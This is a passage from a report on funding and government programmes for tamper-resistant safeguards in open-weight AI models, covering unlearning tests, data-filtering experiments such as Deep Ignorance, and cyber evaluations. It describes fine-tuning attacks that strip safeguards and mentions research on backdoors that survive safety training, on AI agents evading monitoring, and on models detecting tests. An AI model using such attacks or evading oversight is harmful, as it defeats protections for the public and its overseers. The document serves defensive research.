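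The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran the fund at first. The 2024 calls described the fund as independent of its donors and open to applicants who criticised them. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close, the labs' association, the Forum, took over management. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects about urgent obstacles in AI safety and security.

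### Open Philanthropy's test for unlearning

Open Philanthropy made a much larger offer in early 2025. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) set out a plan to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and substantially more if enough good applications came in. Grants would usually be between $50,000 and $5 million, and could pay for anything from computing credits to a new research organisation. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, which is Transformer's main funder, supported about $12 million worth of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The new call was a considerable expansion, even if the two figures do not cover exactly the same kinds of work.

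The call covered 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy starred eight that it was especially eager to fund and warned that it would set a high bar for three others. "Robust unlearning" was among the remaining ten, though the other four areas in its group, on attacking and defending models, all had stars. No area was devoted to tamper-resistant training or pretraining data filtering. Open Philanthropy cautioned that the selection favoured subjects its evaluators knew well and did not rank research by importance.

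Some work on durable safeguards could still have fit under a starred area. One covered practical uses of methods that examine or change a model's inner workings, and Open Philanthropy named robust unlearning as a possible use. Another covered alternatives to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train the model on those inputs. Open Philanthropy cited circuit breaking as a promising alternative. Applicants in this second area had to improve the model itself without relying on filters or monitors around it, as a durable safeguard also requires, but they did not have to show that the improvement would survive fine-tuning.

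In another starred area, researchers would give a model a backdoor, a hidden bad behaviour that appears only on certain inputs, and try to make it persist through safety training. They might learn something about what survives later training, but the purpose was to find out whether developers can detect and correct bad behaviour, and the call as a whole was mainly about AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them.

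Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a detailed guide to the 21 areas, gives the reasons for including unlearning. A developer might remove a model's knowledge of virology so that the model could not help more people build biological weapons, or its knowledge of how AI companies monitor their systems, in case an AI agent tried to evade the monitoring. The guide adds that unlearning ought to protect against the theft of a model's weights. The section on unlearning does not discuss the deliberate publication of weights, although someone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same things with the weights as a thief can.

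Applicants in this area had to judge their methods by Deeb and Roger's test. A red team receives the model's weights and some of the removed facts, and tries by any means to make the model answer questions about the other removed facts. If it succeeds, the knowledge was still in the weights.

Open Philanthropy concluded, partly from Deeb and Roger's results, that existing methods "utterly fail" to remove information. Roger worked at Anthropic, so a researcher at a frontier lab had helped design the test a philanthropic funder would use to judge outside work. Open Philanthropy preferred this test to more lenient ones because it distinguishes unlearning from ordinary safety training, which may only stop a model from using what it knows.

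The test is both harder and easier than the usual measurements of tamper resistance. It is harder because the red team can train for as many steps as it likes. TAR could be reported as resisting 500 steps of fine-tuning, but it would pass this test only if a determined attacker could not recover the knowledge at all. Open Philanthropy listed TAR among the methods it wanted tested this way.

This test is easier to pass because the red team does not have the missing facts. A model whose developer filtered its training data well should pass, since it never learned most of them. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable texts could teach such a model the missing material for less than $100. The test therefore represents the threat from a thief who hopes to get unfamiliar information out of a stolen model. A person who downloads an open-weight model may be in the same position,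 or may already have research papers to train it on. A pass would show that the model lacks the knowledge, but it would not show that restoring it is expensive.

Open Philanthropy also suggested a project on facts that a model has inferred without reading them. This matters for filtering too, because a model might work out some of the content of the removed documents from the ones that remain.

The call closed on 15 April 2025. It remains unclear which unlearning projects won money, and how much. Open Philanthropy also paid for research through other organisations, including a $12 million grant that FAR.AI uses to make smaller grants. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* lists four of these, all to researchers whom experts had nominated. One, to Ashwinee Panda at the University of Maryland, is for making alignment more secure against fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, with methods for every stage of a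 model's development. This is the clearest case of an award for durable safeguards in any of these programmes, but FAR.AI does not state the amount. The other three are for explaining the decisions of superhuman systems, automated red-teaming, and a broad study of robustness that includes data poisoning and model stealing.

### UK AISI's Challenge Fund and Alignment Project

UK AISI had already worked on open-weight models when it began offering grants. Its first grant programme awarded up to £200,000 each to 20 projects. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes them as research on safeguarding society and critical infrastructure, such as financial markets and healthcare. The programme did not target protections inside a model.

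The Challenge Fund, which opened on 5 March 2025, was a better match. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists awards of £50,000 to £200,000 per project for universities and nonprofits in Britain and abroad, and mentions attackers who try to bypass safeguards as one of the problems to address. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* puts the whole fund at £5 million, enough for 25 projects at the highest award or 100 at the lowest.

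Applicants to the UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund had some reason to think that durable safeguards would qualify. The institute's research plans list the misuse of open-weight models, attacks through fine-tuning services and direct manipulation of a model's weights among the problems to work on. In June 2025 the institute revised the fund's priorities to follow its research agenda more closely, according to *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. By then the fund had received more than a hundred applications.

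The size of the grants limited what applicants could propose. The maximum grant would have covered only about half of the computing for *Deep Ignorance*. UK AISI also paid in arrears, at first on completion of a project and later every month, so a small nonprofit would have had to find the money for a large training run up front. The institute would consider one advance payment in exceptional cases. These terms would have been less of a problem for a team that wanted to attack existing defences or build a new one for a downloaded model.

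A notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the British government's website for public contracts, lists a closing date of 1 August 2025 and a contract start date of 1 April 2026. UK AISI does not appear to have published a list of winners, so the £5 million is the amount offered, and the share that went to durable safeguards is unknown.

Much more money went into the Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropies. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced total funding of £27 million and the first 60 awards. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft joined at the same time, and Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had backed the project from the start, but UK AISI does not say how much these three gave. Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries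 sent more than 800 applications, and UK AISI shortlisted 101 of them.

The public statements differ on how much of the money the first round used. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* said the £27 million was available for research and promised a second round in summer 2026. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later reported that the first round had given over £27 million to more than 60 projects, and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. The later figures imply an average award of at most about £450,000, within a permitted range of £50,000 to £1 million.

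The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals for the project: to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security even when they try to, and to design systems that do not try. Both goals address danger from the AI system's own behaviour. The project did not focus on tampering, where a person removes a model's safeguards in order to misuse it, although a method for one problem may sometimes help with the other.

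UK AISI's example awards fit these goals. Economists at Yale, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere will study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and physicists at Stanford will try to make the results of training more predictable. The nonprofit LawZero is developing a system called Scientist AI, which tracks where its information from the web came from and how far to trust it. LawZero's project comes closest to work on training data, but it is meant to help a model separate fact from opinion and avoid picking up bad behaviour, not to keep hazardous knowledge out.

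Another award went to three researchers at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen in Germany. The institute's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) says that the money will support five people for two years to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them. None of these four projects is about tampering with open-weight models or filtering hazardous material from their training data. But four out of 60 is a small sample, and UK AISI probably picked its three examples to show the range of disciplines, so the other 56 may include projects on durable safeguards.

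The frontier labs paid for outside safety research, but through pooled funds with broad aims. OpenAI's contribution to one of these, the Alignment Project, is larger than the whole Challenge Fund. Only the AI Safety Fund is known to have asked for work on tamper resistance. Meta, whose Llama models researchers used for many of the attacks and defences, is not a named donor to either pooled fund.

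### Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn and Canada

Several other funders appear in this record mainly as partners. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded, contributed to both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. It also had its own call for AI safety proposals, SAFE-AI, and Open Philanthropy directed researchers there if they needed other sources of money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave to the AI Safety Fund and is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to organisations concerned with the long-term future.

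Canada took part in the Alignment Project from its launch through the Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, the research organisation that had supported some of the people behind the first defences. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) announced the project's call for proposals on CIFAR's website. There are no separate figures for the two organisations' contributions. Any grants that Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund or the Canadian programme made directly for durable safeguards would add to the sums here, but their amount is unclear.

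### The State Department turns to biological and chemical models

The American government entered later and focused on a different kind of model, chemical and biological AI. In June 2026 the Department of State's *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models* (2026) offered $4 million to identify, evaluate and develop safeguards against the misuse of these models. The money came from the Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund. The department expected to make three awards, though a single project could request the full amount. Companies, universities and nonprofits could apply, but the lead organisation had to be based in the United States.

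Such models include protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as a chatbot's model learns from text. Maiwald and colleagues had tested data filtering on models of this kind, so research on durable safeguards would have suited the call. But "safeguards" can also mean customer checks or limits on who may use a model, and the department invited proposals on any part of its programme. The $4 million is therefore the most that research on durable safeguards could receive. Applications closed on 21 July 2026, and the department's notice gives the expected number of awards but no recipients.

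### Money offered and money awarded

The table separates the sums funders offered from those they are known to have awarded. Each sum covers a whole programme, and work on durable safeguards may have received only part of it.

| Programme | Offered | Awarded | Awards for durable safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2024 | Up to $750,000 a project | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI Safety Fund, second round | $350,000 to $600,000 a project in biosecurity and cybersecurity | More than $5 million to 11 grantees, including two other fields | None evident from the titles; FAR.AI's may be a tampering evaluation |
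| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | About $40 million | Unclear | Unclear |
| FAR.AI's grants | $12 million from Open Philanthropy | Four listed grants, without sums | One, partly on fine-tuning attacks |
| UK AISI Challenge Fund | £5 million | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Over £27 million, by UK AISI's later account | None among four described projects; the rest uncounted |
| US State Department, 2026 | $4 million | Unclear | Unclear |

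Some researchers also received support outside these competitions. Geodesic Research, a British nonprofit founded in July 2025, studies how pretraining data affects a model's later behaviour. Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, joined its staff. In a request for $450,000 on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, Geodesic reported that UK AISI had given it about $500,000 worth of time on H100 chips for the first quarter of 2026. This was slightly more than the computing contract for *Deep Ignorance* was worth, and nearly twice the largest grant the Challenge Fund offered.

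Geodesic mainly aims to make models better behaved rather than to remove dangerous knowledge. But its work rests on a similar premise, that safety training added at the end wears off under fine-tuning, so developers should act earlier. Before Geodesic existed, its founders also received $210,000 from Open Philanthropy and $124,660 from UK AISI for a project. The purpose of those two grants is unclear, so they cannot be counted as funding for pretraining research or durable safeguards.

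Geodesic had free use of the government's chips, but said that its bottleneck was staff, since it still had to pay people to design and interpret its pretraining experiments. The $450,000 it wanted would keep it going for six months while it waited for larger donors. About $330,000 would pay the salaries of three researchers, and the rest would pay someone to run its operations. Geodesic described itself as the only organisation outside the frontier labs in a position to do pretraining safety research openly and at scale. It was raising money when it said this, and EleutherAI had already published *Deep Ignorance*, but the claim does suggest that there were few such groups.

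These records are not enough to calculate total funding for durable safeguards. The programmes add up to tens of millions of dollars, but nearly all of that was for other subjects or for awards whose recipients are unknown. Adding them up would also count some money twice, since FAR.AI's grants came from Open Philanthropy. The only award that clearly included defences against fine-tuning has no published amount, and the largest contribution clearly connected to pretraining was a loan of chips to a group with a somewhat different aim.

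## 2023 to 2026: what government institutes did about open-weight models

UK AISI awarded grants and lent chips, and its own researchers also studied open-weight models. In 2025 they helped carry out *Deep Ignorance*, the main experiment on data filtering. Government bodies elsewhere mostly tested models or published guidance. None of them is known to have required an open-weight developer to adopt a durable safeguard.

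### UK AISI moves from testing to safeguards

The British government set up UK AISI in November 2023, and at first the institute mainly tested what new models could do. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, and its technical team had more than 30 people by May. In late 2024, UK AISI and the US AI Safety Institute jointly tested two closed models before their release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

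The misuse of open-weight models became a stated concern in March 2025, when UK AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* listed it as one of three challenges for the institute's Safeguards Analysis team, which was hiring scientists and engineers. The other two were the misuse of hosted models and outsiders tampering with a model's training data, inputs or weights. The institute thought new research might prevent the misuse of open-weight models or help society withstand it.

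UK AISI published *Our Research Agenda* in May 2025. Its safeguards team was now studying ways to reduce misuse of open-weight models, including unlearning and filtering pretraining data, and "whether feasible solutions exist". The team also wanted methods that remove one narrow harmful ability without making the rest of the model worse, which TAR had failed to do.

The team had experience breaking safeguards before it began this work. It had attacked early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (filters for hosted models), studied why fine-tuning services are hard to defend, and used tampering attacks to test unlearning methods. A separate team planned to fine-tune open-weight models to find the limit of their abilities, which is similar to a tampering evaluation.

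Open-weight misuse was still a small part of UK AISI's broad programme. It was one of four future objectives for the safeguards team, in an agenda that also covered cybercrime, fraud, manipulation and AI systems that escape human control. It is unclear how many people worked on it. UK AISI kept some of its methods and aims secret, and left its work on the misuse of scientific knowledge out of the agenda. Researchers have tried filtering most in biology, so the public record may understate what the institute did.

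The published work grew. In August 2025 the institute issued its ratings of methods for managing open-weight models, and the UK AI Security Institute added a sample checklist for developers to explain how they had managed the risks of a release. In October 2026 it published a test of data filtering in protein models.

### Safeguards against synthetic abuse imagery

UK AISI also advertised for a *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards* to develop safeguards against synthetic child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, a problem that open-weight models were already causing. Most offers would be between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. The researcher would not be expected to handle the images.

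The institute described the job as developing safeguards against tampering, but most of the example projects would not change the model itself. The researcher would design automatic checks that hosting platforms could run on uploads, and ways to recognise the small add-on files that adapt an image model to produce abuse material. Platforms could then block those files, and app stores and makers of operating systems could enforce similar rules. These measures would make altered models harder to find without making the original model harder to alter.

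UK AISI argued that this work belongs in government because it involves the Home Office, the communications regulator Ofcom and platforms covered by Britain's Online Safety Act. A university team could invent a screening tool but would have less influence over whether platforms used it.

Creating or possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in Britain however it is made, so developers could not directly test whether their models would produce it. UK AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from December 2025, describes legislation the institute helped shape to remove this obstacle. The measures, introduced a month earlier, would let the government authorise a small number of organisations to run such tests under strict conditions.

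The same day, the institute and Thorn, a child safety organisation, published a safety protocol for developers and hosting platforms. It covered model design and the response to misuse. But UK AISI warned that tests before release could not fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models that offenders run on their own computers. It planned to concentrate on what happens after release. The scale of the problem helps explain this choice. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had found 3,512 AI-generated abuse images on one dark-web forum in a single month.

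### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

UK AISI had tracked the cyber abilities of leading models since 2023, and the best had always been closed. In July 2026 it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public analysis of the gap between open and closed models. The institute gave both kinds of model the same tasks, matched each open model with the closed one that performed most like it, and counted the months between their releases. It put the gap at four to seven months. Its internal tests had found a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

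The first test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw or working out what an unfamiliar program does. They ranged from tasks for people with a technical background but little security knowledge to tasks for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second test, The Last Ones, was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. Its 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute ran each model ten times and averaged its progress.

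| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The headline figure therefore fits GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, better than it fits DeepSeek's model. UK AISI also considered results from the simulated network weaker evidence, because the institute had few such networks to test on. A model might stop partway through an attack because it lacked a hacking skill, or because it could not keep to a long plan.

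Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open models' safeguards hardly interfered with the tests, even though nobody had removed them.

UK AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as the time defenders have to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. The gap also limits the time for building durable safeguards. Developers have to filter training data before pretraining, so a developer whose model will match today's closed models in half a year may need to choose its data almost immediately. Cyber ability may also be especially hard to filter out because it depends partly on ordinary programming skill.

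The estimate is based on two open models and one kind of ability, and it may not predict the next gap. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in cyber ability the institute had seen, and GLM-5.2 had not matched them. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, used outside data and gave a somewhat different result, a gap of four to eight months between open and closed models.

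A few weeks after GLM-5.2 came out, Kimi K3, a stronger open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, partly closed the gap with the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports a joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, which four closed models had done before it. But the network had no active defenders, and K3 did much worse than the best closed models at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. It never managed to run arbitrary code on the target in 41 exploit tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20.

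### The United States monitors and evaluates

The American government had proposed measuring this gap two years earlier. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of powerful models with public weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce, conducted it and received 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) compared three policies: restricting such models, monitoring them while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting them. NTIA chose monitoring, finding too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future.

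NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between when a new ability first appears in a leading closed model and when it reaches an open one. Restrictions would work best during that time. If the gap in cyber ability is four to seven months, a government that waits for evidence from closed models has very little time to gather it, agree on a response and implement it.

NTIA knew that fine-tuning could remove an open model's safeguards. It recommended that the government support outside research on reducing the risks, through grants or free computing time. Its example was research on explaining how models work, not on making them resist tampering, though it left room for other approaches.

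The US AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a draft released for public comment in January 2025, advises developers to fine-tune a model when testing what it can do, and to consider attackers who hold its weights. It also advises them to consider delaying or limiting the release if the remaining risk is too high. This is good advice for open-weight developers, but following it was voluntary.

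The draft also says that academics and outside researchers can develop new safeguards, while government agencies can study sensitive risks in classified settings, enforce the law and encourage a community of independent testers. On this view, the government's role was more to support and check research on durable safeguards than to do it.

President Trump rescinded Biden's order the same month. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) noted in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, that by July 2025 the country had no enforceable rules specifically for open-weight models. CAISI later evaluated open-weight models from China, including DeepSeek's and Moonshot's. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, which agrees with UK AISI's result on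 short tasks. GLM-5.2's overall abilities were about six months behind.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's refusals. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused any of ten exploit-development tasks without an obviously malicious purpose. It answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

These tests measured the safeguards as Z.ai had released them. CAISI had downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers, but it did not test any version with the refusals removed. It acknowledged that removal was possible and treated its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The evaluation therefore does not measure how durable the safeguards are. A tampering evaluation could have measured this, and would have required some fine-tuning of the same weights.

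MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, has looked for companies to run open-weight models for federal evaluations. CAISI may soon be able to test more models as a result.

### The European Union, Canada and Singapore

The European Union (EU) has gone further in law, through an AI Act that places duties on developers of general-purpose models. In July 2025 it published a voluntary code of practice to help them comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt core safety measures before release. It encourages open-weight developers in particular to focus on these early safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model. The French open-weight developer Mistral had reportedly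 committed to the code, but it was too early to know whether others would.

Canada's AI safety institute had partnered with UK AISI by May 2024, and the two later worked together on the Alignment Project. Its own research on open weights, if any, is harder to trace. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus on research priorities includes data filtering. The consensus could guide researchers and funders, but it does not bind companies.

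| Body | Built durable safeguards | Evaluated open-weight models | Set expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Yes, with EleutherAI and Oxford | Yes | Voluntary checklist and protocol |
| NTIA | No | No | Advised the American government |
| US AI Safety Institute, later CAISI | None evident | Yes, with refusals left in place | Voluntary draft guidance |
| EU | Unclear | Unclear | Voluntary code, linked to binding law |
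| Canada's institute | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Singapore Consensus | No | No | Priorities for researchers |

### What an institute can do, and what it cannot

Computing power is a government institute's most useful advantage in this field. UK AISI promised its recruits ample computing power, and few university groups could devote as much chip time to one experiment as the institute lent Geodesic Research.

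Access to secret knowledge may matter nearly as much, because filtering training data or testing a model for dangerous abilities requires someone to decide which knowledge is dangerous. The U.S. AI Safety Institute noted that information about some weapons risks is closely guarded and that developers may lack the necessary experts. UK AISI can consult people with this knowledge because it works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, its defence laboratory and other national security bodies.

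UK AISI also sees some companies' models before release. This early access helps it judge what open models may be able to do a few months later, but matters less for building safeguards, because any university can download an open-weight model and experiment on it. The access also depends on the companies' goodwill, and UK AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations". It has announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well, but none with the Chinese companies that make most of the leading open-weight models.

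Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations in their tests. The institutes could warn people but had no power to make Moonshot, a Chinese company, delay the release, filter its data or retrain the model.

The American government appears to have left open-weight models out of its main review of AI risks. MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that little is known about this voluntary programme except that it apparently excludes them. One argument for the exclusion is that reviewing safeguards is pointless if anyone can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also get round the safeguards of closed models,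 and that this is no reason to do without them. Still, the argument has some force while removal takes minutes. A durable safeguard would weaken it, because the model officials tested would be closer to the one wrongdoers could use.

MacCarthy proposes banning models that fail a review and enforcing the ban through hosting platforms and cloud companies. Private copies would survive, but ordinary users would have more trouble finding and running them. Governments could also pay developers for safety. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the American government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet performance and safety standards. If those standards included resistance to tampering, developers would have a commercial reason to adopt the methods that institutes and universities had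 tested. Developers in China would not qualify for the money, so Hedlin suggests sharing the methods with them, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

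## August 2025 to early 2026: data filtering is tested by a nonprofit, a government institute and two labs

By mid-2025, researchers had repeatedly shown that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning could undo defences added after training. In August, three groups published results on filtering the pretraining data instead. EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford found that filtering makes hazardous knowledge much harder to restore. Anthropic reported a moderate loss of such knowledge but did not test whether fine-tuning could restore it. OpenAI, which had filtered the data for its open-weight gpt-oss models, found no clear effect.

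### How the *Deep Ignorance* team filtered its data

Stella Biderman of EleutherAI had the idea for the experiment. Kyle O'Brien, also of EleutherAI, led the filtering and pretraining, and Stephen Casper of UK AISI led the attacks.

O'Brien and colleagues first built a list of terms that are common in texts about dangerous biology and rare elsewhere. They started from about 15,000 scientific papers that the makers of the WMDP benchmark had marked as hazardous, and used Llama 3.3 70B to pick out the technical terms. They kept a term only if the hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in WMDP's biology papers, which left 6,178 terms.

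When the team tested the list on labelled documents, it caught 98% of those on the hazardous subject, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about that subject. The second stage, a small classifier trained on almost 200,000 labelled documents, was meant to restore some of the harmless ones. Filtering all the data took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips. Preparing the list and the classifier and then filtering the data added 0.83% to the computation needed to train one model.

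Every model learned from 550 billion tokens, of which 500 billion were web text. The last 50 billion came from a mixture with more scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and questions with answers. The two main filtered models differed only in this last phase:

- Under the "strong" filter, the team removed every document with two or more listed terms throughout training.
- Under the "weak" filter, it did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but in the last phase it let the classifier reinstate documents.

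The filtered models trained on a little of their text twice to match the unfiltered model's token count. Since the models were otherwise identical, any large difference between their scores should come from the filtering.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP's biology questions, but a model can do well on these without knowing much biology. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, and three other models all answered the same third or so of the questions correctly when they saw only the answer options. The team therefore made two stricter tests. One leaves out the questions that all three models guessed correctly. In the other, the model never sees the four options together, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability of following the question.

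The table gives the results in per cent. Guessing gives 25% on the three hazard tests.

| | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, first phase | 0 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Documents removed, last phase | 0 | 5.0 | 9.4 |
| All hazard questions | 52.8 | 41.2 | 39.9 |
| Hazard questions that are hard to guess | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Hazard questions without visible options | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
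| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.0 | 57.9 | 55.5 |

Without the answer options, both filtered models scored about as low as guessing would. They stayed well above chance on the multiple-choice versions, so they had kept either some knowledge or some skill at eliminating wrong answers. Their general abilities hardly changed, although the team had removed about a twelfth of the web documents, many of them harmless. O'Brien and colleagues had not expected so little effect, and concluded that filtering too little is a more common danger than filtering too much.

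To save money for further training runs, the *Deep Ignorance* team stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size, scored 72.4% on the same questions. None of the *Deep Ignorance* models had been through chat training. The study therefore shows that filtering can keep knowledge out of a small and rather weak model, which is easier than doing the same for a model that was trained on far more text and can reason about it.

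### How they withstood attack

The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. It fine-tuned them on WMDP's own collection of hazardous papers, from which the benchmark's questions came, so the attacker had better study material than a real one could expect. Each attack covered 305 million tokens and took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. (This is more than three times the chip time in the later estimate by Maiwald and colleagues.)

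All the models learned something from this, but the filtered ones still ended noticeably below the unfiltered model. A model protected by circuit breaking, the leading method for finished models, returned to the unprotected level after a small part of the same training. Circuit breaking also failed when the team fine-tuned on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, while the filtered models' hazard scores did not change. The second result may matter more to a company that wants to adapt an open model to its own documents, because it would not accidentally remove a filtered model's protection.

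Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning already has the chips, software and skill to run thousands, so O'Brien and colleagues rely on good training texts being scarce. They mention that WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. That figure probably overstates an attacker's cost, because part of it paid for test questions an attacker does not need. But the most dangerous information, which WMDP leaves out, should be harder to collect.

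A more basic weakness is that filtering keeps knowledge out of a model's weights but doesn't stop a user from putting it in the prompt. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers, then tested the models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they were given it. A filtered model that can search the web might therefore find the knowledge that was filtered out.

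How much this helps a wrongdoer is uncertain. The team wrote questions that a layperson with the abstract could answer easily, so the test measured whether a model can look something up, not whether it can plan an experiment. Someone who can search for the information may not need the model, although a model might explain material that the person could find but not understand.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model solved part of the problem, because circuit breaking disrupts the model's processing of the subject even when the facts are in the prompt. The combination resisted several kinds of attack better than either method alone. But no model in the study withstood an attack in which the team first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

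O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models falsehoods, rather than only withholding hazardous knowledge. Anthropic researchers had earlier changed a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, so the team had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with wrong facts and mixed these into the last phase of training. This gave no clear improvement over filtering, and it raised the hazard scores on several tests. The team suspects that text that sounded like biology, even when false, made the models better at guessing.

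Casper said in the University of Oxford's (2025) announcement on 12 August that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper supports a weaker claim, because the models did learn under attack and the combined attack succeeded.

### Who supplied the money and the chips

*Deep Ignorance* relied on several sponsors. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, donated the chips that EleutherAI used to develop the filters. The attacks ran on Isambard, a British computing cluster that the GW4 group of universities and the Met Office help maintain. The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship partly supported O'Brien. Prime Intellect, another computing company, helped the team when hardware failed during pretraining. It is unclear who paid for the largest item, the $476,000 pretraining contract.

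The British government may have contributed mainly researchers. Seven of the ten authors listed UK AISI as an affiliation, two of whom also listed Oxford, and none listed a frontier lab. EleutherAI and its partners published the models and code but withheld the documents they had filtered out.

### Anthropic's experiment

A week after Oxford's announcement, Anthropic published its own study, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a wider range of topics than *Deep Ignorance* covered. Like O'Brien and colleagues, they trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text, with the same number of examples. Anthropic calls the models medium-sized but does not give their exact size.

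The team spent much of its effort finding the harmful text. It built classifiers in six ways, from searching for dangerous names to giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet written instructions. To compare them, it had Claude write a test set of harmful and harmless documents. Sonnet did best, scoring 0.96 out of 1, but was far too expensive to run on a whole pretraining dataset. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.94 and was cheap enough to run on all of it.

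Using Sonnet to check the small model's decisions should have produced the best filter, but a model pretrained on the data it filtered knew slightly more about weapons than the unfiltered one. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because real web pages differ too much from the documents Claude had written. They could discover the problem only by pretraining a model. They chose to filter with the small model alone.

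Filtering lowered the model's score on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost a third of its margin above chance. Scores on general knowledge, programming and prose did not fall significantly, while results in mathematics varied with the filter setting.

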